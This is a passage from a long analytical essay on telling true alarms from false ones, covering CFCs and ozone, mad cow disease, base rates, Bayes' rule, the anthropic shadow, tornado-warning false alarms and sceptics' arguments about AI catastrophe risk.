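Rowland sent a draft of the paper to Paul Crutzen, a specialist in stratospheric ozone. Rowland (1995) recalls in his *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry* that Crutzen responded by inviting him to lecture in Stockholm. So at least one leading insider was taking the idea seriously by April 1974. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978.

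Estimates of ozone loss changed repeatedly. Molina and Rowland predicted a loss of 7 to 13% over a century, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992). American scientific panels put the eventual loss at 7.5% in 1976 and 16.5% in 1979 (Jacobs, *New assessments of ozone depletion*, 1980). According to a British government report, such figures meant little because scientists understood the process so poorly. The panels' estimates fell to 5 to 9% in 1982 and 2 to 4% in February 1984, according to a timeline from NJIT, an American university.

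That October, British scientists measured a 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica. No model had predicted it, and the scientists at first suspected their instruments. In 1986 two research groups attributed the loss to chemical reactions involving thin clouds in the polar stratosphere. DuPont, a leading manufacturer of CFCs, publicly backed worldwide limits that September, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol a year later.

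Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone, but they did not foresee that the loss would be fastest over Antarctica, where their estimates were far too low.

### Mad cow disease

Richard Lacey's numbers were wrong in the other direction. Lacey, a professor of microbiology at Leeds University, warned that people could catch bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, from beef. BSE slowly destroys the brains of cattle, and he expected it to appear in people as a form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), which is always fatal. He specialized in infectious disease, worked outside the ministry responsible for BSE, and admitted that he had done no experiments on people or animals.

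In 1990 Lacey called for the slaughter of six million cattle, about half the national herd. That year a parliamentary committee, quoted in Kelly's article on Lacey, accused him of drawing "sensational conclusions from incomplete evidence". In 1996 researchers in Edinburgh described a new variant of CJD in ten people, probably caused by BSE. Lacey told Times Higher Education (*Uncowed bearer of bad news*) that he had predicted in 1990–91 that the first human cases would come in 1996.

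He was right about infection but wrong about its scale. In 1991 he forecast 1,500 to 9,000 cases of CJD a year. *Mad about bad food*, an August 1996 profile in The Independent, quotes his most likely figures as 50,000 cases a year at the peak and half a million over 20 years. He also mentioned a potential 5 million deaths. The disease had killed 177 people in Britain, according to *More Brits could still die from human form of mad cow disease*, a post on the food safety blog barfblog. If that count is roughly right, his forecast of half a million was about 2,800 times too high. More people may yet fall ill because the infection can stay hidden for decades, but the 20 years his forecast covered are over.

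Precautions probably saved some lives. Since late 1989, slaughterhouses had been removing the brain, spinal cord and other risky organs from most cattle. But Lacey already knew about this precaution when he made his forecast of half a million nearly seven years later, so it cannot explain why his forecast was so wrong.

Lacey was more careful in print. His 1998 article, *Science has failed to deliver the facts*, called any figure "nothing more than a guess". He wrote that 18 million people apparently had genes that would allow them to develop the disease if infected. The newspaper's introduction to the article turned this into a warning that 18 million people could fall ill.

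Peter Behan, a neurologist who broadly sympathised with Lacey, said in 1996 that he might be "wrong in the specifics but right in principle". That was a good summary, because the infection was real but the figure of half a million deaths was too high. Anyone who accepted or rejected the whole alarm would have been wrong about one of them.

### Five possible markers

Five features might separate true warnings from false ones. The table shows how well each fits these three cases and the earlier false alarms.

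| Marker | Cases that fit | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nature had already run the experiment harmlessly, which counts against an alarm | Colliders, polywater, New Madrid | Mad cow disease, where the comparison misled people |
| People could check the claim before the disaster, which counts for it | Lead, ozone | Polywater, New Madrid and Y2K were checkable but false or overblown; human infection with BSE was hard to check but real |
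| New data strengthened the claim, which counts for it | Lead, human infection with BSE; the data weakened polywater, Kuwait and Y2K | Ozone estimates fell before the hole appeared; the case for collider black holes grew stronger for a time |
| Qualified critics came round, which counts for it | Lead, ozone, human infection with BSE; seismologists never accepted Browning's forecast | Polywater won over many chemists; experts unanimously backed the 1976 influenza programme |
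| Critics attacked only the claim's strangeness, not its mechanism, which counts for it | Colliders and New Madrid, where critics refuted the mechanism | Lead and ozone, where critics also argued about the evidence |

A harmless natural precedent is the most useful of these. Cosmic rays, water in silica rock and earlier strong tides each gave good reason to doubt an alarm in advance. CFCs had no such precedent because they are synthetic, and the old snow and bones showed that modern lead levels were new.

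But a precedent is reassuring only if it matches the new case. British officials took comfort from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, because people had eaten sheep for centuries without apparent harm, but BSE turned out to behave differently. The precedent in the early collider reviews had a milder mismatch, in the speed of the debris. The lack of a precedent is also weak evidence for an alarm. Nobody had seen 600 oil wells burn at once before 1991, yet Sagan's fears for Asia were overblown.

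How easily a warning can be checked affects how soon people can know whether it is right, but doesn't indicate whether it is. Browning's forecast was among the easiest to check and among the worst. Warnings about the human form of BSE were much harder to check, because no test could identify infected people before they fell ill. Checkability matters more for judging the person who gives the warning. Patterson proposed ways of testing his estimate and carried out some of them, while Browning never formally presented his forecast to scientists.

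New results can be misleading for years. From 1979 to early 1984, official estimates of ozone loss fell from 16.5% to as little as 2%, and someone following them could reasonably have concluded that the danger was fading. Between 2001 and 2004, new theoretical work on black holes made the alarm about colliders seem more plausible than it had in 1999. In both cases the calculations had changed more than the observations. Direct measurements, such as those of Greenland snow or Kuwaiti smoke, were a better guide.

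Expert opinion usually moved towards the truth in the end, though often too late to help. In 1966 the leading authority on leaded petrol, Kehoe, was firmly against Patterson, and told a Senate hearing that he had more experience of the subject than "anyone else alive". He probably did, but he had gained it in a laboratory that the industry paid for. A change of mind is most informative when it goes against the interests of the person or company making it, as DuPont's did in 1986 and Boris Deryaguin's did when he gave up polywater after his own group found impurities in it.

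The way critics argue is the weakest marker of whether an alarm is false. John Ellis of CERN called the campaigners against the collider "nuts", but he also helped to write the safety review that answered them. One toxicologist called Patterson's conclusions "rabble rousing", and Kehoe wrote a detailed scientific reply to them, which was wrong. Critics answered both alarms with insults and technical detail, so a listener would have had to check the replies to tell which alarm was right.

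The markers work better when applied to each claim in an alarm than to the alarm as a whole. By the end of 1996, new data and expert opinion supported Lacey's claim about infection, but not his figure of half a million deaths.

### The Cassandra coefficient

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy, a former White House official, offer a longer list. They call someone whose sound warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. Their "Cassandra coefficient" has 24 criteria under four headings:

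- **The warning.** Has nothing like it ever happened before? Does it sound outlandish, or too big to take in? Could anyone do something about it?
- **The decision makers.** Is it unclear who is responsible? Are they cowardly, busy with an existing agenda, or unable to follow a complicated argument?
- **The person warning.** Is this a proven technical expert who relies on data, questions accepted views and feels personally responsible? An off-putting personality and high anxiety also count.
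- **The critics.** Do they have a personal or professional stake in the answer? Are they reluctant to commit themselves before the science is certain, or do they reject the warning without being experts?

Many of these criteria describe why people ignore a warning, not why it might be true. The campaigners against the LHC would have scored well on several criteria, because they warned of something enormous and outlandish that had never happened, and their critics' careers depended on the collider. The campaigners would have scored badly mainly on technical expertise and data.

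In Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, tried the coefficient on a true warning. Several finance experts had correctly suspected that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. McCluskey rated the person giving the warning high, the decision makers moderate, and the warning and the critics low. He concluded that the method would have made him give the case "somewhat low priority". He admits that Clarke and Eddy might have scored it differently, but a method that gives careful readers different answers isn't much help to an official who has many warnings to assess.

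McCluskey's main objection concerns how the authors found their cases. He thinks they were better than average at choosing warnings worth investigating, but he isn't convinced that they have explained how. If their skill lies in judgement they haven't written down, someone who follows the 24 criteria won't acquire it. One of their Cassandras predicted the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. McCluskey replies that thousands of similarly competent people warn about particular companies, and that he ignores most of them because the ones who turn out to be right look too much like the rest.

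The book's chapter on the Fukushima nuclear accident has a better comparison, because many people warned that Japan's tsunami defences were too weak and officials at one nuclear site listened. The only difference McCluskey could find in the book's account was that the person they listened to seemed more confident, or perhaps louder. That may explain whose warnings are heeded, but the warnings were equally sound.

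### Why the lists are weak

Half of the cases in *Warnings* are past disasters, which Clarke and Eddy chose knowing that the warnings had been right. They give little attention to failed warnings such as Y2K and *The Population Bomb*. The European Environment Agency's volumes on neglected warnings also favor warnings that proved right. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the agency asked experts on well-known hazards to find the dates of the first warnings. Searching this way can turn up an 1898 warning about asbestos, but not early warnings about materials that proved harmless.

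Studying only the warnings that proved right makes common features look like signs that a warning is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been 10 true warnings and 90 false ones, and that people ridiculed 90% of each. A historian who studied only the true warnings would find that people had ridiculed 9 of the 10, and might conclude that ridicule suggests a warning is true. But people would also have ridiculed 81 of the false ones, so only 9 of the 90 ridiculed warnings would be true, the same 10% as among all warnings.

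The five markers were tried on both true and false alarms, but someone who already knew the outcomes chose both the markers and the cases. Five yes-or-no markers have 32 possible combinations, and there are only about ten cases, so some pattern would probably fit by luck. Knowing the outcome also affects the scoring. Kehoe's confidence now looks like arrogance, while the seismologists who rejected Browning's forecast look sensible, though they were just as confident.

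Nobody appears to have tested any of these lists on alarms that were still open. The other half of the cases in *Warnings* were open when Clarke and Eddy wrote, including pandemics, gene editing and artificial intelligence, and a pandemic began less than three years after the book appeared. But people are always warning about pandemics, so one success shows little about the method. A real test would require scoring many open alarms, including implausible ones, publishing the scores and waiting to see which alarms proved right. The wait could be long, since people were still arguing about lead 15 years after Patterson's paper, and if a warning of human extinction proved right, nobody would be left to record the result.

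## What a record of false alarms can show about a new one

No list of hallmarks reliably identifies the true alarms, so many people judge a new alarm by the record as a whole. They argue that most alarms of this kind proved false and that the new one is of the same kind, so it will probably prove false too. Someone can use this argument without understanding colliders or ozone, just as an insurer can price a policy without meeting the driver.

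The argument from past false alarms is stronger than people who raise new ones tend to think, because the false alarms sounded convincing too. Browning and Ehrlich were confident, described a mechanism and had supporters with scientific training. A new alarm that offers only those things looks just like the false ones, so whoever raises it has to produce something the false alarms lacked.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post, responds to people who dismiss warnings about artificial intelligence because earlier alarms proved false. It accepts that the argument has some force but calls it weak, partly because past trends often break when technology changes, as the trend in American horse and mule numbers did.

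The strength of the argument also depends on how many cases there are. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next alarm is true from a record of n alarms, s of them true:

chance that the next alarm is true = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that, before looking at any cases, we thought every possible share of true alarms equally likely. Green and Armstrong judged all 26 of their environmental alarms false. Even if we accept those verdicts, the rule gives the next alarm a 1/28 chance of being true, or about 4%. If 11% of such alarms were true, a run of 26 false ones would still happen about one time in twenty. A record like that justifies calling a new alarm probably false, but it would take about a million false alarms to justify putting the chance at one in a million. The physicists who put the collider risks far lower than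 that relied on physics rather than a count of failed alarms.

### Combining the record with new evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence about a particular case should move us from the base rate. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4.

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | alarm true) / P(evidence | alarm false)

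The last two terms form a fraction called the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how much more often such evidence turns up when an alarm is true than when it is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of alarms of some kind are true, which is odds of 1 to 19. Then a laboratory with no stake in the question looks for the claimed effect and finds it. Suppose that laboratories report such findings for 80% of true alarms and, because of measurement errors, for 10% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the odds become

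1/19 × 8 = 8/19

which is a chance of 8/27, or about 30%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such alarms, 50 are true and 950 false. Laboratories confirm 40 of the true ones and 95 of the false ones, so 40 of the 135 confirmed alarms are true.

The evidence has made the alarm six times as likely to be true, but it is still more likely to be false than true. A second confirmation of the same strength would raise the probability that the alarm is true to 77%, but only if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. For example, ten laboratories that all tested contaminated polywater would have provided little more evidence than one.

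The rule also explains why ridicule was uninformative in the earlier example. People ridiculed true and false alarms equally often, so ridicule had a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds did not change. Evidence with a ratio below 1 lowers the odds. For example, earlier strong tides had not noticeably increased earthquakes, which counted against Browning's prediction.

### Which past alarms to count

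The starting odds for a new alarm depend on which past alarms it is compared with, and people who disagree about an alarm usually choose different comparisons. In a section of *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo points out that most predictions of doom have been religious. He then lists four that many relevant experts supported: a population crisis, the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war. He counts only the population crisis as false.

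The table applies Laplace's formula to four possible classes, then adds the same laboratory finding as before, which has a likelihood ratio of 8. The number of religious prophecies is invented, and the other verdicts come from the people who made the lists.

| Reference class | Record | Chance that the next is true | Chance after the laboratory finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies of doom | 200, all false | 0.5% | 4% |
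| Green and Armstrong's environmental alarms | 26, all false | 4% | 23% |
| Mazur's health alarms | 31, of which 13 false | 58% | 92% |
| Petillo's expert-backed alarms | 4, of which 1 false | 67% | 94% |

With identical evidence, the answer ranges from 4% to 94%, depending on the base rate. Bayes' rule offers some help, because choosing a narrower class is the same calculation as starting with a broad one and adding evidence, as long as somebody has counted the cases. In the example of 1,000 alarms, a laboratory had confirmed 135. The base rate among those 135 is 30%, exactly what we got by starting with all 1,000 and adding the laboratory's finding as evidence.

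A fact used to choose which past alarms to compare with a new one shouldn't be counted again as evidence about it. For example, someone who starts from the track record of expert-backed alarms has already taken the experts' support into account.

Ideally, the class would match the new alarm in everything that affects whether it is true, but such a class would contain almost no past cases. A broad class would contain many that may be irrelevant. The best compromise is to match the features that help explain why alarms turn out true or false. A prophecy drawn from scripture and a calculation about chlorine may both predict disaster, but we learn nothing about chlorine from the prophecy's failure. It also helps if someone chose the class before knowing the outcomes and then checked each verdict. Neither Green and Armstrong's class nor Petillo's, which he put together from memory, passes this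 test.

A reference class can also become misleading when conditions change. *Memetic Judo #1* credits Connor Leahy, who has campaigned on the dangers of AI, with the idea of a technology's "blast radius". A sword can do more damage than a club, an exploding TNT factory can destroy a city block, and a nuclear arsenal can level many cities. As the largest possible accident grows, a record made up mostly of weaker technologies may understate the danger of new ones. This is a good reason to be careful with old records, but it doesn't show that any particular new technology is dangerous. The LHC, for example, accelerated particles to higher energies than any earlier machine and was harmless.

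Often several reference classes are reasonable, and working out the answer for each is more honest than defending one. The differences between the answers may not affect the decision. If a precaution is worth taking at a probability of 4%, there is no need to settle whether the true probability is 23% or 94%.

### The clean record that survivors always find

Anyone alive to check past alarms about human extinction will find that they were all false, whether the danger was small or large. The same problem arises when people cite the Earth's survival of cosmic rays as evidence of safety.

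*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) examines this problem for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. It argues that people who estimate these risks from history will underestimate them, because they can't find in their own past any disaster that would have prevented them from existing.

Their simplest model has one period of history, in which a huge eruption happens with probability P. If it happens, humans survive with probability Q. Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets like the Earth. On 500 of them there is no eruption, and people are still there afterwards. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with people on them, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. In general,

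P(eruption | people survive) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true chance of an eruption is one in two, 5.5 times the frequency that survivors see. The gap widens as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody could survive an eruption, survivors would never find one in their past, however common eruptions were. For events certain to cause extinction, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They criticise the cosmic-ray argument for this reason, including how CERN's 2008 review used the solar system's long survival.

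The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 compares a known chance of eruption with what survivors would see. Real survivors don't know the chance and have to estimate it from what they see. Their survival is also evidence about that chance, and the factor leaves it out.

An example with small numbers shows how the two effects combine. Suppose people survive one eruption in ten, as before, and survivors look back over 11 periods and find one eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

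- Getting through all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11.
- Among people who do get through, finding exactly one eruption is about 4 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2, because histories with few eruptions are the ones people survive.
- Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

One eruption in 11 periods is therefore good evidence that the chance of an eruption is near 1 in 11 per period, the same estimate we would make without considering the anthropic shadow. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues consider why survivors see few eruptions but neglect how unlikely their survival would have been if eruptions were common.

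People often explain the shadow by comparing it to a fishing net with six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish with it learns nothing about whether the pond also has small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If someone who knew the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it, the large holes are good evidence that the pond has no small fish. Likewise, we could not have observed our own extinction, but our survival is still evidence about how often extinction happens.

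He also imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where no eruption can harm her. Jill could have found out that life on Earth had ended, but she learns that it has lasted for a great many generations and concludes that deadly eruptions must be rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. The only important difference is that he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should make him expect more eruptions than she does.

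His argument relies on a disputed view about evidence. Suppose someone knows all about the world except which person in it she is. When she learns her identity, she should favour possible worlds with fewer people, because any particular identity is more likely to be drawn from a small population. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, so similar reasoning could change what both Jack and Jill should believe. Thomas thinks people should simply match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations, without worrying about bizarre ones, though he admits that philosophers disagree.

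Even so, Jill's case is hard to answer. If Thomas is right, the early collider reviewers made no mistake in counting the Earth's survival as evidence, and Tegmark and Bostrom's correction was unnecessary. The correction made little difference in practice. Their method, which avoids relying on survival, implies that natural events like vacuum decay happen no more often than about once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas's direct calculation from the same model gives once in 4.5 billion years.

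For alarms about human activities, the disagreement matters less than it seems, because few such alarms have been tested. Suppose there have been ten extinction alarms, each about an activity that went ahead. Humanity would have survived all ten only about one time in a thousand if each alarm had a 50% chance of being right, and about 60% of the time if each had a 5% chance. On Thomas's view, the clean record therefore rules out a 50% chance but barely distinguishes 5% from zero. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow can't use the record to rule out even 50%.

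### What survivors can still learn from

Some evidence is usable whichever side is right about the anthropic shadow, because people would be alive to see it whether or not the disaster had happened. Many hazards vary in size, and people survive the smaller disasters and can count them. Astronomers can also look at places where a disaster would not have harmed us. They count exploding stars in other galaxies, and can use a census of the Sun's neighbourhood to estimate the chance that a passing black hole will wreck the solar system.

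These comparisons have limits. The Moon's craters hardly erode, so they preserve a record of asteroid impacts, but in 2010 Ćirković and colleagues wrote that scientists could not date enough of them precisely. Most of the large craters also come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago, so they are a poor guide to the present rate of impacts.

Near misses are also evidence. Ćirković and colleagues' best example is the eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago, which they say may have left only about a thousand people alive. A near miss shows that a danger is real and that some safeguards failed, but also that something prevented the full disaster. So a lack of near misses can be reassuring. If we expect a danger to cause ten near misses for every disaster, a long period with neither is much better evidence of safety than the absence of disaster alone, because a near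 miss leaves survivors who could have seen it.

The best evidence about a claimed danger usually comes from testing the mechanism directly, rather than from counting past alarms. Examples include the survival of white dwarfs exposed to cosmic rays, flights through the smoke over Kuwait and chemical analysis of polywater.

### How memory and publicity distort the record

People also judge by the alarms they happen to remember, which can skew their estimate of how many were false. Suppose there have been 100 alarms, 70 false and 30 true. If writers remember 80% of the false ones and 20% of the true ones, their list will contain 56 false alarms and 6 true ones, so about 90% of alarms will seem to have been false. If they remember 20% of the false ones and 80% of the true ones, about 37% will seem to have been false.

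Both kinds of forgetting happen. False alarms make good stories, while a true alarm that people acted on soon becomes ordinary regulation, and few drivers now think about lead when they fill up. Writers on neglected warnings have the opposite habit. Petillo's list has a gap too, since it leaves out the influenza programme of 1976, which the country's leading experts backed unanimously. (He might reply that influenza was never a threat to human existence.)

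People mostly remember the alarms that were widely publicised. Hardly any of the predictions sent to the American earthquake council became as famous as Browning's, so a count of famous alarms would miss nearly all of them. If most of the missing predictions also failed, the record of famous alarms makes earthquake prophets look more reliable than they are. So the bias doesn't always favour people who dismiss alarms, and nobody can correct for it without knowing what is missing.

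### When to act on an alarm that is probably false

As with the influenza programme of 1976, it can make sense to act on an alarm that is probably false. The test for whether Kraft should check its controllers is one case of a general rule. Let p be the probability of the harm and C the cost of a precaution. If the harm comes, the loss is H without the precaution and a smaller amount, h, with it. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pH. With it, the expected loss is C + ph. The precaution therefore pays on average when

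C + ph < pH

which we can rearrange as

p × (H − h) > C

H − h is the loss the precaution prevents. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm times the loss prevented exceeds its cost. One that costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking whenever the chance of harm is above 1%, even though people who follow this rule may find that 98 of every 100 alarms they act on were false.

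About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, and even when a tornado does appear, it misses most of the houses in the warned area. Sheltering can still be worth the time. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, and values that time at $2.7 billion a year. That is about $11.50 an hour, or $6 for half an hour in the basement. If we value preventing a death at $10 million, half an hour of sheltering is worthwhile when it cuts a person's risk of death by more than about one in 1.7 million.

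The total cost is harder to justify. If everyone had sheltered throughout every warning, the $2.7 billion would have been worth spending only if it prevented about 270 deaths a year, leaving injuries aside. Tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama on one day in April 2011, but most years are much milder. During the period the estimate covers, forecasters warned whole counties. They now warn only the area in the storm's path, so fewer people shelter unnecessarily and the cost is lower.

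### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

False alarms may also lead people to ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and tornado warnings are one of the few cases where anyone has measured it.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. With other factors held equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, roughly the typical difference between an area and the average, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. The result held when they measured the ratio over different areas and periods.

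The two economists counted casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings. Tornadoes might be deadlier in places with many false alarms for some reason other than the false alarms.

Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 households in areas affected by 17 storms between 2008 and 2010, usually within a few weeks of the storm, and asked what the household had done. Their results support Simmons and Sutter. In a county with a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds that it had sheltered rather than done nothing were about 39% lower.

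People seemed not to know how often their warnings were false. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from one to ten, 65% answered one or two, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50% in most of the areas. Their answers did not predict what they had done. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who haven't noticed them, so the ratio may reflect some other difference between the counties. Only 11% of the sampled phone numbers led to an interview, and Trainor and his colleagues urge caution about the result.

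The evidence against the effect comes from a larger, later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto 2019), which surveyed about 4,000 adults online in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people protected themselves. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. However, the average respondent lived in a county where about 87% of warnings had been false over the previous five years, and nearly a third lived where every warning had been false, so the study is a weaker test of how people behave where warnings are usually right.

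Other researchers also disagree. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) accepts that a high false alarm ratio makes warnings less effective over time, and recommends that agencies be open with the public to limit scepticism. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the researcher Katharina Hembach-Stunden says more cautiously that much of the research "hints toward" such an effect. That seems about right for tornadoes, where a moderate effect is more likely than none but nobody has shown how it works.

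If false alarms do cause deaths, forecasters might save some lives by warning less often, but they will miss more tornadoes. The National Weather Service has moved in this direction. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (2025) found that the service had met its target for false alarms in nine of the previous twelve years, but had consistently missed its targets for detecting tornadoes and for warning people early enough. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* quotes an explanation that forecasters had only raised the threshold for giving a warning, without becoming more skilful. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his own study with Sutter had found that false alarms and short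 notice did about equal harm, so reducing one while increasing the other would save few lives.

Listeners reasonably trust a source less after many false alarms, because by Bayes' rule those alarms should lower their estimate of p. They make a mistake only if they ignore a warning when p is still high enough to justify the precaution.

How far this applies to outsiders' alarms about catastrophe is uncertain. Tornado warnings come from one agency and concern one familiar danger, and people in some places hear them several times a year. Catastrophe alarms come from unconnected people and concern unrelated dangers. Donahoe's false alarm about polywater is a reason to doubt his next warning, but hardly a reason to doubt a chemist who warns about ozone.

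### Enormous losses and tiny probabilities

The rule for action becomes contentious when the possible loss is enormous. If we value each of about 8 billion lives at $10 million, human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Spending $1 billion to prevent it would be worthwhile if the chance of extinction were above one in 80 million. Counting future generations as well would make that threshold much lower.

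No record of past alarms could show that a probability is that small. A safety report might give a figure that low, but the chance that the report contains an undetected mistake could easily be higher. Taken literally, the rule would therefore require governments to pay to guard against almost any frightening theory that nobody had completely disproved. Guarding against a thousand such theories would cost a trillion dollars. Philosophers discuss an extreme version of this problem as "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that even a minute chance of getting it seems to justify agreeing.

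One response to tiny probabilities of catastrophe is to ignore any below some cutoff, but this can mean ignoring a large combined risk. If a million activities each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. Another response is that precautions can also carry tiny risks of enormous harm. Stopping a line of research, for example, might prevent a discovery that would have saved everyone from a different catastrophe. When the probability of harm from the research and the probability of harm from stopping it are both guesses, nobody can say which is larger, so comparing them doesn't help anyone decide whether to stop.

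The rule is easier to defend when it is used to justify an investigation, because a study usually costs far less than abandoning a project. Brookhaven asked four physicists to write a report, and the working group on Browning's earthquake forecast compared it with old tide tables. Even a small chance of uncovering a real danger can justify the cost of such a check. Stopping a collider or evacuating a town costs much more, so it requires a probability supported by evidence.

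## Does the record count against warnings about AI?

Several prominent sceptics dismiss warnings of catastrophe from AI partly because people have feared new technologies before and been wrong. Most of them also have arguments about how AI works, and those have to be judged separately.

### The sceptics' comparisons

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) for his work on neural networks, compares AI with the printing press. At a Paris technology fair in 2026, he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist printing, which later brought mass literacy and the Enlightenment. He sees large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as another way of spreading knowledge. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he called anyone who would block them as dangerous "a medieval obscurantist". *Yann LeCun Tweets* records his proposal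 for a mock "DeTuring Award" for people who keep "scaring everyone with imaginary risks".

His comparison with aircraft engines is more useful. In 2023 TechSpot quoted him as saying that human-level AI had not been invented yet, just as turbojets had not been in 1930, and that engineers eventually made turbojets very safe. He added that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". Engineers usually find and correct the faults in early versions. But this works only if the early failures are small enough to learn from, which people who warn of extinction doubt.

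LeCun called the warnings themselves "extremely destructive". Fortune (2026) reports his view that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will take their jobs and cause human extinction. False alarms can do harm, as the MMR scare did, but he offered no figures to show that warnings about AI have done so.

The economist Robin Hanson compares fear of AI with fear of strangers. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argued that people have long been suspicious of unfamiliar groups, and that not knowing what future AIs will be like leaves room for every kind of fear. He thought many of these fears "unfounded or overblown", and considered the fear that AI will destroy humanity among the most overwrought. Elsewhere he has pointed out that people voice similar worries about immigrants and about young people who question tradition.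 He thinks people mostly fear change in general, and that AI is only the latest change to prompt that fear.

Hanson also argued, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), that it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and the resources had other uses. That was reasonable in 2019, but the argument weakens as more capable systems appear and there is more to study.

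Richard Hanania, a political commentator, wrote that it is hard to think of many voluntarily adopted technologies that did not leave the world better off in the long run. His readers named several, including leaded petrol, CFCs, asbestos and cigarettes. He also listed eight reasons why AI might not destroy us, any one of which would be enough. If each reason had an independent 50% chance of being wrong, the chance that all eight were wrong would be only 0.4%.

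The reasons are related, though, so someone who underestimates how capable AI will become is likely to be wrong about several of them at once. The answer also depends mostly on who writes the list. Using the same method, a pessimist could list eight separate ways for AI to destroy us, give each a 10% chance, and arrive at a 57% chance of disaster.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that because nobody foresaw what printing or fossil fuels would do, nobody can foresee what AI will do either. He considers extinction just one distant possibility among many and concludes that we should "take the plunge".

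### Coffee, trains and extinct ancestors

A popular version of the sceptics' argument compares AI to coffee. A Twitter thread described how people once feared coffee, which turned out to be harmless, and suggested the same would be true of AI. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and widely read blogger, replied that one false alarm shows only that alarms are sometimes false, which everyone already knew.

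He considered whether coffee might stand for a longer list of moral panics that came to nothing. But people also ignored real dangers, such as tobacco and leaded petrol, so the list helps only if someone has shown that needless panics outnumber neglected dangers. Nobody has. (Alexander also doubts that coffee was a false alarm. Kings feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and revolutionaries did meet in them.)

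Alexander noticed that his own side argues in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but experts have also been right, as they were about perpetual motion machines. It is therefore very weak evidence about whether AI will surpass us.

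In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to Cowen, Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Not knowing what would happen would hardly be a reason to relax. Listing 99 harmless reasons for the visit and one harmful one wouldn't show that the risk is 1%, because the 100 reasons need not be equally likely.

He then considers the base rate. A sceptic can say that none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since farming began killed everyone, so the rate is about 0%. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times in human evolution, and that the older species disappeared each time, so the rate is about 100%. He says that choosing between these comparisons takes as much argument as the original question did, and he doesn't claim that the second is right.

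His second comparison also has problems. The older species did not build their successors, and some may have evolved into them rather than been wiped out. Chimpanzees and gorillas have also survived alongside a much more intelligent relative, although they now depend on our goodwill. But the comparison with inventions has a serious weakness too, because no earlier invention could make plans. Whichever comparison we choose, the record alone cannot justify a probability close to 0% or 100%.

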